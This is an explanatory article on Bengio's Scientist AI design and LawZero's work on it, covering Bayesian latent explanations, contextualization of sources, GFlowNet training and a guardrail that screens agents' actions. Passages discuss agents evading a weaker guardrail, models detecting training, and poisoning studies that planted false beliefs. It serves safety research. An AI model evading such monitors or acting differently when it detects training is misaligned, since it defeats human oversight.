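# Human-Readable Explanations as Latent Variables in Bengio's Scientist AI

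## What Scientist AI is and what its explanations are for

Scientist AI is a design for an AI system that explains data and estimates how likely statements are to be true, without pursuing goals of its own. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and 2018 Turing Award winner, proposed it with twelve co-authors in February 2025. LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio founded in Montreal in June 2025, is trying to build it.

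Scientist AI is a response to concerns about AI agents, systems that plan and act by themselves in pursuit of a goal. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues that nobody knows how to specify goals that stay harmless in a very capable agent, and that today's training methods can produce goals nobody chose. The paper divides agency into intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances, which are the means a system has of acting on the world. Bengio and colleagues think the serious dangers require all three, so they keep the intelligence, limit the affordances to reporting probabilities, and try to leave out goals altogether. The resulting system resembles an idealised theoretical scientist, who forms hypotheses about why things happen and works out what follows from them. Its hypotheses are sentences that a person can read and dispute, which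 is unusual in machine learning.

### Reasoning from effects to causes

The design is based on a few ideas from probability. Bengio and colleagues use the example of wet grass, which also serves to introduce these ideas. Suppose that before looking outside one morning, a homeowner thinks there is a 30% chance that it rained overnight, a 10% chance that only the sprinkler ran, and a 60% chance of neither. These probabilities are her prior, meaning what she believes before seeing the evidence. Then she sees that the lawn is wet. Suppose a lawn is wet 90% of the time after rain, 90% of the time after the sprinkler runs, and 5% of the time otherwise, because of dew. These percentages are the likelihoods of the three explanations. The likelihood of an explanation is the probability of the evidence if that explanation is true.

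To update her beliefs she multiplies each prior by its likelihood, which gives 0.27, 0.09 and 0.03, and divides each product by their sum, 0.39. Rain now stands at 69%, the sprinkler at 23% and neither at 8%. These are the posterior probabilities. In general,

posterior ∝ prior × likelihood,

where the sign in the middle means "proportional to".

She never saw any rain. Whether it rained is a latent variable, a quantity that is not in the data but that she infers because it helps explain them. She also assumed that rain wets both the lawn and the street, while the sprinkler wets only the lawn. A causal model makes such assumptions precise with a graph that links each variable to its direct causes and a rule for how those causes produce it. We can use it to answer questions that correlations alone cannot settle. For example, wet streets and wet lawns go together, but the graph shows that hosing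 down the street will not wet the lawn.

Suppose streets are wet 90% of the time after rain, 10% of the time after the sprinkler alone and 5% of the time otherwise. Her probability that the street is wet is the average of these figures, weighted by the posterior of each explanation, which is about 65%. If she had settled on rain as the best explanation and ignored the other two, she would have said 90%. Part of the safety case for Scientist AI is that averaging carries uncertainty about the explanations into the answer. Ordinary training does not push a neural network to spread probability among explanations that fit the data equally well, so the network can end up more confident than the data justify.

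The sum takes a minute with three explanations, but a realistic list has no obvious end (sleet, a burst pipe, a neighbour with a hose, and every combination of these). Exact calculation soon becomes impossible, so any working system has to approximate.

### The 2025 design

Bengio and colleagues divide Scientist AI into two components, a world model and an inference machine. The world model generates causal theories and weights each one by its posterior, given the observed data. The prior is higher for shorter theories: each extra bit needed to write a theory down halves its prior probability, so ten extra bits divide it by 1,024. The likelihood is higher for theories that predict the data well. The inference machine takes a question with its context, X, and a candidate answer, Y, and returns the probability of Y given X. Ideally, that probability would be the average over all theories, just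 as the householder averaged over her three. Since nobody can list all theories, a neural network learns to approximate the average.

Bengio and his colleagues separate the world model from the inference machine because, they argue, describing how the world works takes far less information than answering questions about it. For example, the nine rules of the board game Go fit on a page of code, but playing it well takes a large neural network. The Go program AlphaGo surpassed human players because it could practise on games generated from the rules and did not depend on imitating experts. Similarly, the world model would generate artificial cases for training the inference machine, including rare and dangerous situations that hardly occur in real data.

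The analogy with Go is somewhat too favorable to the proposal, because a Go program is given the rules. The paper concedes that methods of this kind have generally done worse when a system must learn its world model, and that researchers have so far tried the relevant inference techniques only on short theories in narrow domains.

The paper defines the long-term design by three properties:

1. The theories and the questions both consist of logical statements, in natural language or in a formal language, and the statements that the world model produces form causal models.
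2. Each question has a single correct probability according to the world model, and the outputs of the inference machine approximate it.
3. The explanations can include latent variables, so the system can also estimate the probability of things nobody observed, such as the hidden cause of a measurement or a possible course of future events.

Together, these properties make a readable explanation a latent variable. A hidden quantity would be a statement such as "it rained overnight", with a probability attached, rather than the long list of numbers with no agreed meaning found in most neural networks. Requiring a single correct answer also helps with safety, because if the training procedure accepted many answers equally, the choice among them could become a way of influencing people. A real network will only approximate the correct answer, though, and Bengio and his co-authors treat the remaining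 error as a central research problem.

The system also keeps no memory between queries, and two identical queries get the same result. Bengio and his co-authors reason that an agent needs a lasting record of its aims and situation, which this design has nowhere to store. Training fits the network to a fixed set of data and never rewards it for effects in the outside world.

A user could still turn the system into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do next, carrying out each answer and feeding the results back in. To guard against misuse, the paper suggests having another copy of the system check questions and answers for danger. Even a passive forecast can change what it forecasts, as when a published election prediction sways voters. The paper therefore suggests asking for forecasts on the assumption that nobody will see the answer. It also calls for more research on the possibility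 that agency could emerge unintentionally.

### How this differs from a language model

A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, learns to predict the next words in human text, so the probability it gives a sentence depends partly on how people phrase things. It assigns separate probabilities to "It rained overnight" and "There were showers in the night", even though both report the same event. Scientist AI is supposed to assign one probability to the event. The difference also matters because people write false things, so a likely sentence may be false.

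Scientist AI also differs from a language model in how it handles causes. According to Bengio and colleagues, a language model learns to answer directly from text, without separating its knowledge into distinct causal relations. Its training text also doesn't come with the correct explanation of why each passage exists. They grant that language models may be good at suggesting hypotheses, because people write a great deal about causes and reasons, and in the near term they propose adapting an existing model for this purpose. In the long term, they plan to train from scratch, because a network that has learned to imitate people may have picked up human drives.

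### What the explanations are for

One purpose of the explanations is to let people question an answer. The system would first summarize its reasons. A human or another AI could then ask what justifies any step, and keep asking, much as scientists do when they review each other's work. Suppose the system answers that a compound will probably harm patients. A toxicologist could ask which mechanism it is proposing, how probable it considers that mechanism, and what evidence raised that probability. She might accept the mechanism but reject the dose, which she could not do if the system gave only a probability of harm.

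The 2025 paper acknowledges that this transparency is limited. The theories would be readable, but the network that draws conclusions from them mostly would not. The paper compares the network to a physicist who knows the equations for flowing water but judges by intuition where a splash will land, and can't explain how. Further questioning could bring out increasingly detailed reasons, but the quick answer would remain opaque. Whether the stated reasons are the ones that produced the answer is a separate problem.

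The other purpose is to support a guardrail that checks an AI agent's proposed actions before the agent takes them. For each action, Scientist AI would consider the plausible readings of a safety rule, estimate the probability that the action violates at least one of them, and reject the action if that probability passes a threshold. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI SAFETY*, give the example of an agent that proposes to install a software patch. The guardrail would estimate both the chance that the patch fixes the fault and the chance that it interrupts an essential service or opens a new security hole.

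Suppose two theories fit the evidence equally well. Under one, the patch is harmless. Under the other, it has a 10% chance of shutting down a hospital network. Averaging the two gives a 5% risk, so a system that rejects any risk above 1% would block the patch. A system that had settled on the harmless theory would have allowed it.

Blocking an action requires only the probability estimate. The explanation matters to anyone judging whether the estimate is sensible, especially an operator who wants to overrule it. An explanation might also improve the estimate. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, compare it to a proof sketch, which can justify more confidence in a conjecture than a direct guess would.

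According to the 2025 paper, a guardrail of this kind must be at least as capable as the AI it guards, because a more capable agent could find ways around it. Scientist AI would therefore have to match the strongest commercial agents in capability to guard them.

### The 2026 design and its names

The 2026 paper puts the design into mathematical form and reorganises it. A step called contextualization first labels each record in the data as either a factual observation, such as a direct measurement or a proven theorem, or a communication act, meaning that a named source said something. A network called the Predictor learns from these records to estimate the probability of any statement given others. It can answer immediately, or a component called the Explainer can first propose latent statements that bear on the question. The Predictor then estimates how probable those statements are and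 averages over them, and the system can return them with the answer as its explanation. Ordinary program code, called the scaffold, surrounds the Predictor and releases or withholds each answer. Any agency the system needs belongs in this code, where people can inspect it.

The Predictor corresponds to the inference machine of 2025. The world model's work is now split between the Explainer, which proposes causes, and the Predictor, which weighs them. The Explainer also works on a smaller scale than the world model did, since it suggests statements relevant to one question at a time and does not need to produce a whole theory. LawZero's non-technical overview of the project describes much the same division between a "generator" and a "neutral estimator".

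### How far LawZero has got

No complete Scientist AI exists as of December 2026. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, and intends to use Scientist AI first as a guardrail.

Funding is no longer the obvious obstacle. LawZero grew out of Mila, the Quebec AI institute that Bengio also founded, and started in June 2025 with about US$30 million from donors. In August 2025, LawZero (2025) announced a Gates Foundation grant, which brought the total above US$35 million, according to The Logic's *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research*. In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and testing "core components" of the system.

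On September 16, Canada and Germany jointly committed a much larger sum, up to CAN$300 million according to LawZero (2026). That is about US$216 million at the exchange rate in The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026). The money is for a larger research team, an office in Berlin and dedicated computing infrastructure in Canada, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (2026).

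The published research is mostly theory. LawZero's research page features one experiment, which used existing language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters and involved neither a Predictor nor an Explainer. The researchers disturbed a model's internal activity while it processed one sentence of a text, either by blanking out part of that activity or by adding random noise. They then asked the model which sentence they had disturbed. The models identified it easily, often with perfect accuracy. The result bears on whether a model could tell that it is in training, because developers use the blanking technique during training.

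At least one essential part of the system also lacks a finished method. The Predictor is supposed to train only on contextualized data, but the July 2026 version of the formal paper lists the requirements that contextualization must meet and gives no complete algorithm for it.

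## Why the hidden causes are written as true-or-false statements

A neural network can predict well without hidden causes that people can read, but Bengio and his colleagues want the causes written as sentences. This is partly because a statement has a probability of being true, which can be used in calculations, and partly because sentences can distinguish a fact from somebody's claim about it. They also expect the best theories to be readable anyway, because short theories that take little computation to use tend to be, but this is the weakest of the three arguments.

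### The probability of an event and the probability of a wording

In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues call a sentence a valid statement if it asserts a property of the world that is either true or false. "It rains in Montreal on January 1st, 2030" is valid, although nobody knows yet whether it is true. "Hello!" and "Red is the best color" are not valid on their own, but adding context can turn them into valid statements, such as "Yoshua said hello" and "Yoshua prefers red". Every valid statement names a variable with two possible values, true and false.

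Writing the hidden causes as true-or-false statements lets us calculate the probability of a whole argument. Suppose a highway engineer reasons that heavy rain will fall tonight (probability 0.7), that the river will then flood (0.5), and that the flood will then close the road (0.8). Each figure assumes that the earlier steps came true, so she can multiply them to get the probability that all three happen, which is 0.28.

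As Bengio and colleagues pointed out in 2025, she could not do this with the probabilities that a language model gives to words. Such a model splits the probability of one event among "Heavy rain will fall", "It's going to pour" and every other wording, so the probability of a written argument depends partly on how many ways each step can be worded. If each of the three steps has ten equally likely wordings, any one version of the argument has a probability of 0.28 divided by 1,000, or 0.00028. With twenty wordings per step, the probability falls to 0.000035.

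One could avoid much of this by asking a language model a yes-or-no question and reading off the probability of "yes". But the model learned from human text, so that probability may be closer to the chance that a person would say "yes" than to the chance that "yes" is correct.

The 2026 design does not merge paraphrases automatically either. Each string of words names its own variable, so the Predictor has to learn to give the two sentences about rain the same probability. The paper lists paraphrase and translation tests among the checks for a working system. The design adds a standard for these tests, because the Predictor has made an error if it gives the two sentences different probabilities. The same difference would not be an error in a language model, which estimates how likely each wording is.

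A critic on the forum LessWrong objects in *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* that a formal language that maps onto reality is extremely difficult, if not impossible, to construct, and that researchers have been trying for decades. The design mostly avoids this problem by using ordinary language, which already has words for nearly everything people want to ask about. But ordinary language is vague. For example, a light drizzle at dawn may or may not count as "rain overnight". The 2026 paper proposes that the Predictor spread its probability over the plausible readings instead of settling on one. That seems right, but the resulting number mixes doubt about the weather with doubt about the word "rain", and a user who wants to separate the two has to ask a more exact question.

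Ordinary language also makes it possible to ask a network about things that nobody has observed, as Bengio explains in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, a talk on the project. A sentence gets its meaning from its words, so a network that has learned how words combine can handle such questions, provided the words keep their usual meaning. In older probabilistic models, a variable gets its meaning from examples of its values, so nobody can ask about a variable that never appears in the data.

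### Truth and assertion

A bigger problem than paraphrase is that people write false things. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained eight language models on false documents about capital cities. At the highest dose, the models gave the planted answer to 95.8% to 100% of direct questions. Their choices in a game that used the same facts changed much less, by 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points compared with models trained on matching true documents.

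The proposed remedy is contextualization, which Bengio calls a "truthification pipeline" in the talk because it turns sentences that might be false into sentences that are true. It rewrites most text as a communication act, with the source, venue and date attached. Factual syntax is the wording reserved for latent hypotheses and for factual observations, including the outputs of computations that someone has run. For a hypothesis, this syntax only marks the question as one about the world, without presuming that the hypothesis is true. The Predictor then has to assign it a probability.

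The 2026 paper illustrates this with the Flat Earth Society, which claimed in its FAQ in 2025 that the Earth constantly accelerates upward at 9.8 m/s². The pipeline would record the true statement that the society made this claim. The claim itself becomes a latent hypothesis. According to the paper, this hypothesis should get a negligible posterior probability because it conflicts with most of the data.

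Under Requirement 4.6 of the paper, whenever a question involves a source asserting X, the Explainer must include "X is true" among the possible causes. It can add other causes, such as the author's motives. Without this requirement, a system that records who said what could explain every text by its author's habits and never assess whether the text is true. The requirement also trains the Predictor on factual syntax in subjects where the data contain few measurements or proofs.

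### What a second source adds

Suppose X is "compound C is toxic", with a prior of 0.1, and suppose a laboratory will report that C is toxic with probability 0.6 if it is and 0.05 if it isn't. (The numbers are only for illustration.) One laboratory reports that C is toxic. The two products of prior and likelihood are 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 and 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045, so the posterior is

0.06 / (0.06 + 0.045) ≈ 0.57.

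The report is 12 times as likely if C is toxic as if it is not, so it raises the odds of toxicity from 1:9 to 12:9, a posterior of 0.57. A second laboratory that independently reaches the same result multiplies the odds by 12 again, to 16:1, and the posterior rises to 0.94. But if the second laboratory copied the first, it would have reported the same thing whether or not C was toxic, so the posterior stays at 0.57. If there is an even chance that it copied, the posterior is 0.67.

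A pure imitator would learn only how often laboratories report that C is toxic, which is 0.06 + 0.045 = 0.105, and not the probability that C is toxic. More reports would not fix this. After a hundred independent reports we could be practically certain that C is toxic, but the imitator's forecast for the next laboratory would never pass 0.6, because even when C is toxic only 60% of laboratories report it.

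The example also shows that the system has to estimate how reliable each source is and which sources copied from others. People seldom say when they are copying. Each record includes the source, venue and date to help with these estimates.

In *The Scientist AI*, LawZero's non-technical overview, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues imagine an internet flooded with text saying that the Earth is flat. They argue that each such text would make an ordinary language model worse, but in a contextualized dataset would only improve the system's understanding of the people who write such things. This is too optimistic as a claim about contextualization alone. If the system treated the posts as independent reports like those of the laboratories, three of them would multiply the odds of a flat Earth by 1,728, and a few dozen would overwhelm almost any prior. Contrary measurements and a good model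 of why people post protect the system from this error. Contextualization preserves the information needed for such a model, but the system still has to learn it.

### Whether the true explanation would win

Experiments on existing language models suggest that labels achieve little by themselves. *Believe It or Not* (2025) added a notice to false training documents, saying that someone had inserted them to make models believe something false. The models recognized the notice when asked about it, but training on the documents still shifted their beliefs. *The SMeL Test* (2025) found a similar weakness in models that were reading sources instead of training on them. No model reliably kept an untrustworthy source from influencing its summary, even when told to ignore that source. Language models have an internal signal for truth, but according to research reviewed in *Emergence of Linear Truth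 Encodings in Language Models* (2025), it amounts to consistency with most of the training examples.

Requirement 4.6 adds the need to estimate "X is true" as a separate cause, which none of these models had to do. LawZero has not yet published an experiment that shows whether this requirement helps.

The requirement also only makes X a possible cause. X will help explain the text only if facts explain text better than habits of speech do, which the 2026 paper assumes they usually will. A single fact, such as the toxicity of compound C, can account for laboratory reports, product warnings and news stories in several languages, while an explanation based on who says what has to account for each of them separately. Facts also have to be consistent with one another, whereas two people can make contradictory claims and the records of both claims will still be true.

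This is plausible when the false claims are inconsistent with one another, but less so when they are consistent. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small language models on mathematical problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters put 59% of its probability on the correct solution, where 50% would mean no preference. Smaller models showed no preference. When the wrong solutions followed a consistent false rule, models of every size generally showed no preference, although one such rule was an exception.

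Krestnikov used ordinary text predictors and gave them no measurements to check the solutions against. Scientist AI would have measurements, and in physics or medicine these should often be enough to choose between competing solutions. They would help much less with questions about people's intentions or secret dealings, where nearly all the evidence is testimony.

### Sorting the records

All of this depends on sorting the records correctly, and the 2026 paper still lacks a complete method for doing so. Filing a false claim as a fact is a much worse mistake than filing a true claim as a communication act, because the true claim still counts as evidence. The formal model assumes that every observation is true, so a false claim filed as a fact gets probability 1, and no amount of contrary testimony can lower that probability. So it makes sense that the pipeline treats text as a communication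 act by default.

That default leaves few statements that count as facts. Bengio treats even the claims in scientific papers as communication acts, and most measurements also reach a dataset because somebody wrote them down. The paper's example of a verified fact, that the Earth orbits the Sun, is hardly a direct measurement or a proof. Somebody has to decide which such statements count as facts, and the paper leaves some of those decisions to the pipeline's designers. It also acknowledges that an attacker might target the pipeline.

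### Contested and moral claims

Some philosophers think moral sentences express attitudes and are neither true nor false, while others think they are true or false like any other claim. Building a pipeline that sorts sentences by whether they can be true seems to require choosing between these views.

Bengio and colleagues say that Scientist AI does not have to settle whether moral claims have truth values. People on both sides of that question agree that "Agent A said 'torture is wrong'" is true or false, so the pipeline can record that statement without assuming either view. If moral claims do have truth values, they add, Scientist AI is not guaranteed to find them, just as human scientists are not. Their argument for its accuracy covers only claims with a determinate truth value.

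The reply works for the records but not for the latent statements. If "torture is wrong" is a claim about the world, Requirement 4.6 puts it among the possible causes as soon as someone asserts it, and the Predictor must give it a probability. If it is a preference, like the sentence about red, the requirement does not apply. Someone has to choose between these treatments, which is the commitment the approach was meant to avoid.

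Writing the hidden causes as true-or-false statements is less of a problem for a guardrail than it might seem, because people define what counts as harm. Designers describe a harmful event in ordinary language. The paper describes choosing the right event as a very difficult normative question and does not resolve it. In the talk, Bengio said that society should decide, ideally through democracy. Once designers have named an event such as a patient's death, the Predictor can estimate its probability without making a moral judgment. It would have to make one if the event were "a serious injustice".

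### Whether short theories are readable

The 2025 paper also argues that readable theories would end up with higher posterior probability than unreadable ones. The prior favors short theories, and limited computing power favors theories that take little computation to use. When a theory's predictions take too much computation, the inference machine approximates them badly, underestimates how well the theory fits the data, and so gives it a lower posterior probability.

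Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with quantum physics, whose equations are short and very general. A simulation based on them may work for a small molecule. Larger molecules would require too much computation, so the system would do better with the approximations of chemistry, which are less general but easier to compute. For living things, it would likewise do better with the concepts of biology. Human scientists arrived at these abstractions, and Bengio and colleagues expect Scientist AI to favor similar ones, in the form of small causal mechanisms with only a few variables each.

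Human science shows that readable theories can predict well, at least with the help of simulators, but it doesn't show that every short theory is readable. How short a theory is depends on the language it is written in, which the Scientist AI proposal doesn't specify. Even in English, a system could shorten a theory by coining words. Suppose a new concept takes 200 bits to define and saves 10 bits each time the theory uses it. After 20 uses, the savings equal the length of the definition, and each further use makes the theory shorter overall, whether or not any person has ever had that concept. Scientists also coined terms such as "gene" and "entropy", and students learn them. But a theory with ten thousand new terms would be hard for anyone to read, and it could still be very short compared with the data it explains.

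The argument from saving computation also weakens as the machine gets more computing power. Chemistry is more useful to it than quantum physics only because it lacks the computing power for the physics. As that limit eases, a Scientist AI would have less reason to use concepts of a size that suits people. Yet the proposal relies on more computing power to make the system more accurate.

A readable theory can also get its causes wrong. The LessWrong critic argues that no system can deduce the correct causal model from data without acting on the world or making causal assumptions. A commenter on *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* replied that useful assumptions are easy to find, such as that causes generally come before effects and that people are usually right when they describe causes. The 2026 design builds in the order of time, and its data can include experiments that people have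 already run. Some ambiguity will remain. In the paper's own example, the data cannot show whether an object's mass in kilograms determines its mass in pounds or the reverse.

Some regularities may have no short description. People recognize faces easily, but nobody has written down a compact rule for it. The 2025 paper allows a theory to include a learned numerical predictor as a "last resort" in such cases. The rest of the theory would stay readable. For example, a doctor might see that a learned predictor took a scan as input and produced the statement "the lesion is malignant". She could check how often the predictor is right, but not why it is right.

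Bengio and his coauthors expect the prior to keep such components rare, because they take so many bits to write down. How rare they are depends on the amount of data. A predictor with a million parameters of 16 bits each adds 16 million bits to a theory, so it has to save more than that in describing the data. It almost certainly could not do so with a thousand laboratory measurements, but with a billion photographs it would need to save only slightly more than 0.016 bits on each, which an opaque component would easily do.

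## How explanations are proposed and weighted

A system that represents hidden causes as statements must still determine which statements to consider and how probable each one is. The Scientist AI proposal uses neural networks to approximate the sum over all possible explanations that Bayes' rule requires. Bengio's group at Mila has worked on such networks since 2021, mostly on small problems.

### Why exact calculation is out of reach

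Twenty true-or-false statements have about a million possible combinations of truth values, and a hundred have about 10^30. The system also has to consider which statements cause which. In *Natural Building Blocks for Structured World Models*, Da Costa, Ansari and colleagues (2025) count more than 10^12 possible causal graphs for just ten variables, before considering which variable goes where in the graph.

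The hard part is inferring causes from effects. Bengio and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that to infer rain from wet grass, we have to weigh rain against every other possible cause, including those nobody mentioned.

One standard way to avoid computing the sum is Markov chain Monte Carlo, which moves from one explanation to another by small random changes and spends more time on the probable ones. It can be slow, and it tends to get stuck because the paths between very different good explanations lead through bad ones, which it rarely accepts. It also has to start again for each new question. Bengio and colleagues prefer amortized inference, in which a network is trained once to give approximate posteriors. The training takes a lot of compute, but afterwards each answer is quick.

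### Training a network to match the posterior

A generative flow network, or GFlowNet, learns to produce objects with probability proportional to a given score. When the object is a written explanation z, the network writes it from left to right, one word or word fragment at a time. Multiplying the probabilities of these steps gives q(z), the probability that the network writes z. The score is

R(z) = prior of z × likelihood of the data given z.

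If the likelihood is easy to compute, so is the score of any single explanation. The hard part is Z, the total of all the scores, because we would have to divide by it to get posterior probabilities. A GFlowNet avoids the addition by treating Z as one more number to learn. For each explanation the network tries, training reduces the loss

(log Z + log q(z) − log R(z))².

If the loss is zero for every z, then Z × q(z) = R(z). The probabilities q(z) add up to 1, so Z must equal the sum of the scores R(z). Therefore q(z) = R(z)/Z is exactly the posterior.

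Suppose this time that only three things could have wet the homeowner's lawn, and that no two of them happen together.

| Cause | Prior | Likelihood | Score | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.75 |
| Sprinkler | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.08 | 0.22 |
| Burst pipe | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.009 | 0.03 |

The scores add up to 0.359. Suppose the network estimates this total correctly but still proposes each cause a third of the time. Its loss is then 0.7 on rain, 0.2 on the sprinkler and 6.7 on the burst pipe (using natural logarithms), so the largest correction is to propose the burst pipe less often. The loss falls to zero when the network proposes the causes in the proportions shown in the last column.

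Ordinary reinforcement learning would treat the same score as a reward to maximize. The best strategy would then be to always answer "rain", the highest-scoring answer. Suppose the street is also wet with probability 0.95 after rain, 0.1 after the sprinkler and 0.5 after a burst pipe. Averaging over the three causes, weighted by their probabilities, gives a 0.75 probability that the street is wet. A network that always answers "rain" would give 0.95.

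Some forms of reinforcement learning also reward variety, and these can match a distribution too. For text, some GFlowNet losses are mathematically equivalent to one of these forms, so a GFlowNet is arguably a kind of reinforcement learning. That might seem odd in a design meant to avoid agents, but as in the rest of the training, nothing the network does in the outside world can raise its reward.

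A GFlowNet doesn't need examples of correct explanations, only a way to score the ones it tries. Bengio and colleagues infer that computing power is the only limit on how closely the network can approach the posterior. But the posterior depends on the data, so if the data are poor, a perfectly trained network will accurately represent the large uncertainty that remains.

### Where the method came from

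In *The Consciousness Prior* (2017), Bengio suggested that networks should learn high-level concepts on the assumption that a conscious thought, like a sentence, involves only a few variables. The small causal mechanisms in Scientist AI rest on a similar assumption. Emmanuel Bengio, Moksh Jain and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio, introduced GFlowNets in 2021 to find varied candidates in scientific discovery, where a range of good guesses is more useful than a single best one. Tristan Deleu and colleagues applied GFlowNets to causal graphs in 2022, and in 2023 extended the method to infer a graph and its numerical parameters together.

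Hu, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models*, brought the method to language. They treated a chain of thought, the reasoning a language model writes before its answer, as a latent variable. The probability of an answer Y to a question X is then a sum over all the chains z that could connect them:

p(Y | X) = Σ p(z | X) × p(Y | X, z).

In one of their examples, a cat is hungry at first and later sleepy and no longer hungry. A good z is that she ate a mouse. They scored each chain by the probability that a language model gives to the question, chain and answer in sequence. They then trained a copy of the same model to write chains with probability proportional to their scores. The training loss was a variant of the one above that also compares unfinished versions of a text, since a text could stop at any point.

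"Amortizing Intractable Inference in Large Language Models" first tested whether GFlowNet training could match a known distribution. GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, was asked for random whole numbers up to 100, which should all have been equally likely. The model strongly favored some numbers. Training with PPO, a standard form of reinforcement learning, taught it to give valid numbers but left the bias in place, because every valid number earned the same reward and the model gained nothing by choosing the neglected ones more often. GFlowNet training nearly removed the bias. The KL divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ, fell from 3.37 to less than 0.0001.

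Two experiments with the same model tested reasoning. In the first, Hu and colleagues trained the model on 10, 20 or 50 labeled examples to decide whether a sentence from a movie review stated facts or expressed an opinion. The model wrote ten reasons for each sentence, derived an answer from each reason, and took a majority vote. In the second, it added and subtracted three, four or five numbers using a calculator that could handle only two at a time. They trained it on 50 worked solutions and 1,000 problems with answers alone. All of these had three or four numbers, so the problems with five tested whether the model could go beyond its training. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

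| Method | Reviews, 10 examples | Reviews, 20 | Reviews, 50 | Arithmetic, 3 numbers | Arithmetic, 4 | Arithmetic, 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples in the prompt (20 for arithmetic) | 61.3 | 61.8 | 65.8 | 35.5 | 21.0 | 10.5 |
| Supervised training | 64.3 | 69.1 | 89.7 | 72.1 | 19.6 | 12.8 |
| PPO | – | – | – | 30.6 | 13.7 | 5.6 |
| GFlowNet | 71.4 | 81.1 | 87.7 | 95.2 | 75.4 | 40.7 |
| GFlowNet, then supervised | 75.2 | 78.7 | 89.9 | – | – | – |

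GFlowNet training helped most when labeled examples were scarce. With 50 labeled reviews, plain supervised training did slightly better. GFlowNet training had a large advantage in arithmetic, although the model still failed on most problems with five numbers. PPO did badly partly because the score was flawed, and it found sequences that scored highly but weren't valid calculator instructions. Hu and colleagues argue that a network trained to match the whole distribution is less likely to settle on such sequences.

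They also tested the method on writing. With GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, its continuations of a text were more probable and more varied than those of standard search methods. With five times as much computation, the search methods matched it on probability but not on variety. On five-sentence stories with the fourth sentence missing, a smaller GPT-2 model trained with the method came closer to the original sentence than the same model with supervised training, scoring 0.184 against 0.094 on a measure of similarity in meaning.

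For Scientist AI, these results are better evidence that the search method works than that the explanations it finds are true. A chain scored well if the language model assigned a high probability to the chain and to the answer given that chain, whether or not each sentence was true. Hu and colleagues say that their method improves inference but does not correct errors in the model's knowledge. The chains were also ordinary text, without a separate probability for each claim.

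Kevin Ellis took a similar approach in *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* (2023). He used a language model to propose hypotheses in ordinary language, then explicitly calculated their weights from prior and likelihood. With a prior estimated from human data, the method could predict people's judgments about concepts involving numbers and sets. The 2026 version of Scientist AI similarly separates proposing explanations from weighting them.

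### How the Explainer works

Suppose a homeowner asks whether the street is wet, given that her lawn is wet. In the 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues, the Explainer first proposes a small set of relevant latent statements, such as "it rained overnight" and "the sprinkler ran". It can also propose a structure for them, such as a chain or a causal graph, which determines the order in which to evaluate them. It does not determine whether they are true. The Predictor gives the probability that it rained, and the system draws "true" or "false" with that probability. The system does the same for the next statement, taking the first result into account. Finally, the Predictor estimates the probability that the street is wet given all the values drawn.

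One such run might give 0.95, because rain was sampled as true, and the next might give 0.1. The system averages over many runs. With the numbers above, the average of ten runs would typically be within about 0.1 of the correct 0.75, and the average of a thousand within about 0.01.

A perfect Predictor would not need explanations, because by the rules of probability its direct answer would equal the average over any set of latent statements. Bengio and colleagues therefore describe the Explainer as a means of computational efficiency, not an independent source of truth. A real network may be more accurate on each small step than on the whole question. If its direct answer differs from its average over latent statements by more than sampling error, at least one of its estimates must be wrong, so developers can detect errors without knowing the right answer.

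The Explainer has another job during training. Most statements of interest never appear in the data as observed facts, so ordinary training would not adjust their probabilities. Take the laboratory that reports compound C as toxic with probability 0.6 if it is and 0.05 if it isn't. If the Predictor gives toxicity a probability p, it should expect the report with probability

0.6p + 0.05(1 − p).

Raising p by one percentage point makes the report 0.55 percentage points more likely. When the report appears in the data, training can therefore improve the fit by raising p, even though nobody has observed toxicity itself. The Explainer has to include the truth of any reported claim among its statements, so training can make these corrections on any subject that people make claims about.

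The training objective must be zero when the Predictor matches the posterior and positive otherwise. The GFlowNet loss has this form for a network that samples explanations. But the paper leaves efficient approximation of the posterior to future work, and its accuracy guarantees hold only in the limit of infinite data and computation.

### How far such methods have scaled

The 2025 paper acknowledged that these methods had handled only short theories in narrow domains. Other projects have since inferred larger theories, written as code or equations. They usually use a language model to propose candidate theories and a separate calculation to weight them, as Ellis did.

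In *One Life to Learn*, Khan, Prasad and colleagues (2025) inferred the rules of a survival game from a single playthrough. Their system wrote each rule as a short program with a condition and an effect. One such rule is that a zombie near the player tends to move closer. The system then adjusted the rules' weights to fit what happened, which pushed the weights of wrong rules toward zero. It predicted the game better than a strong earlier method in 16 of 23 scenarios. But the system received the complete state of the game at every step, so it had no hidden causes to infer.

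*Model Discovery Agent* (Murphy, 2026) did include hidden causes. A language model, GPT-5.6-Luna, proposed equations, and the system used Bayesian calculations to weight them and average their predictions. Whenever the equations predicted badly, the system prompted the language model for more. In tests on simulated enzyme reactions, blood glucose and a single neuron, it generally needed fewer experiments than other methods to predict well. These are real scientific models, but each covers one small system. Murphy's system also chose its own experiments, which helps to separate theories that fit passive data equally well, whereas the Predictor has to learn from a fixed dataset.

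Da Costa and colleagues say the core unsolved problem for world models of this kind is learning causal structure and parameters together at scale. They avoid it by largely fixing the structure in advance and searching over only four numbers that describe its depth. Scientist AI could not do this without giving up much of its generality.

### Missed explanations and costly scores

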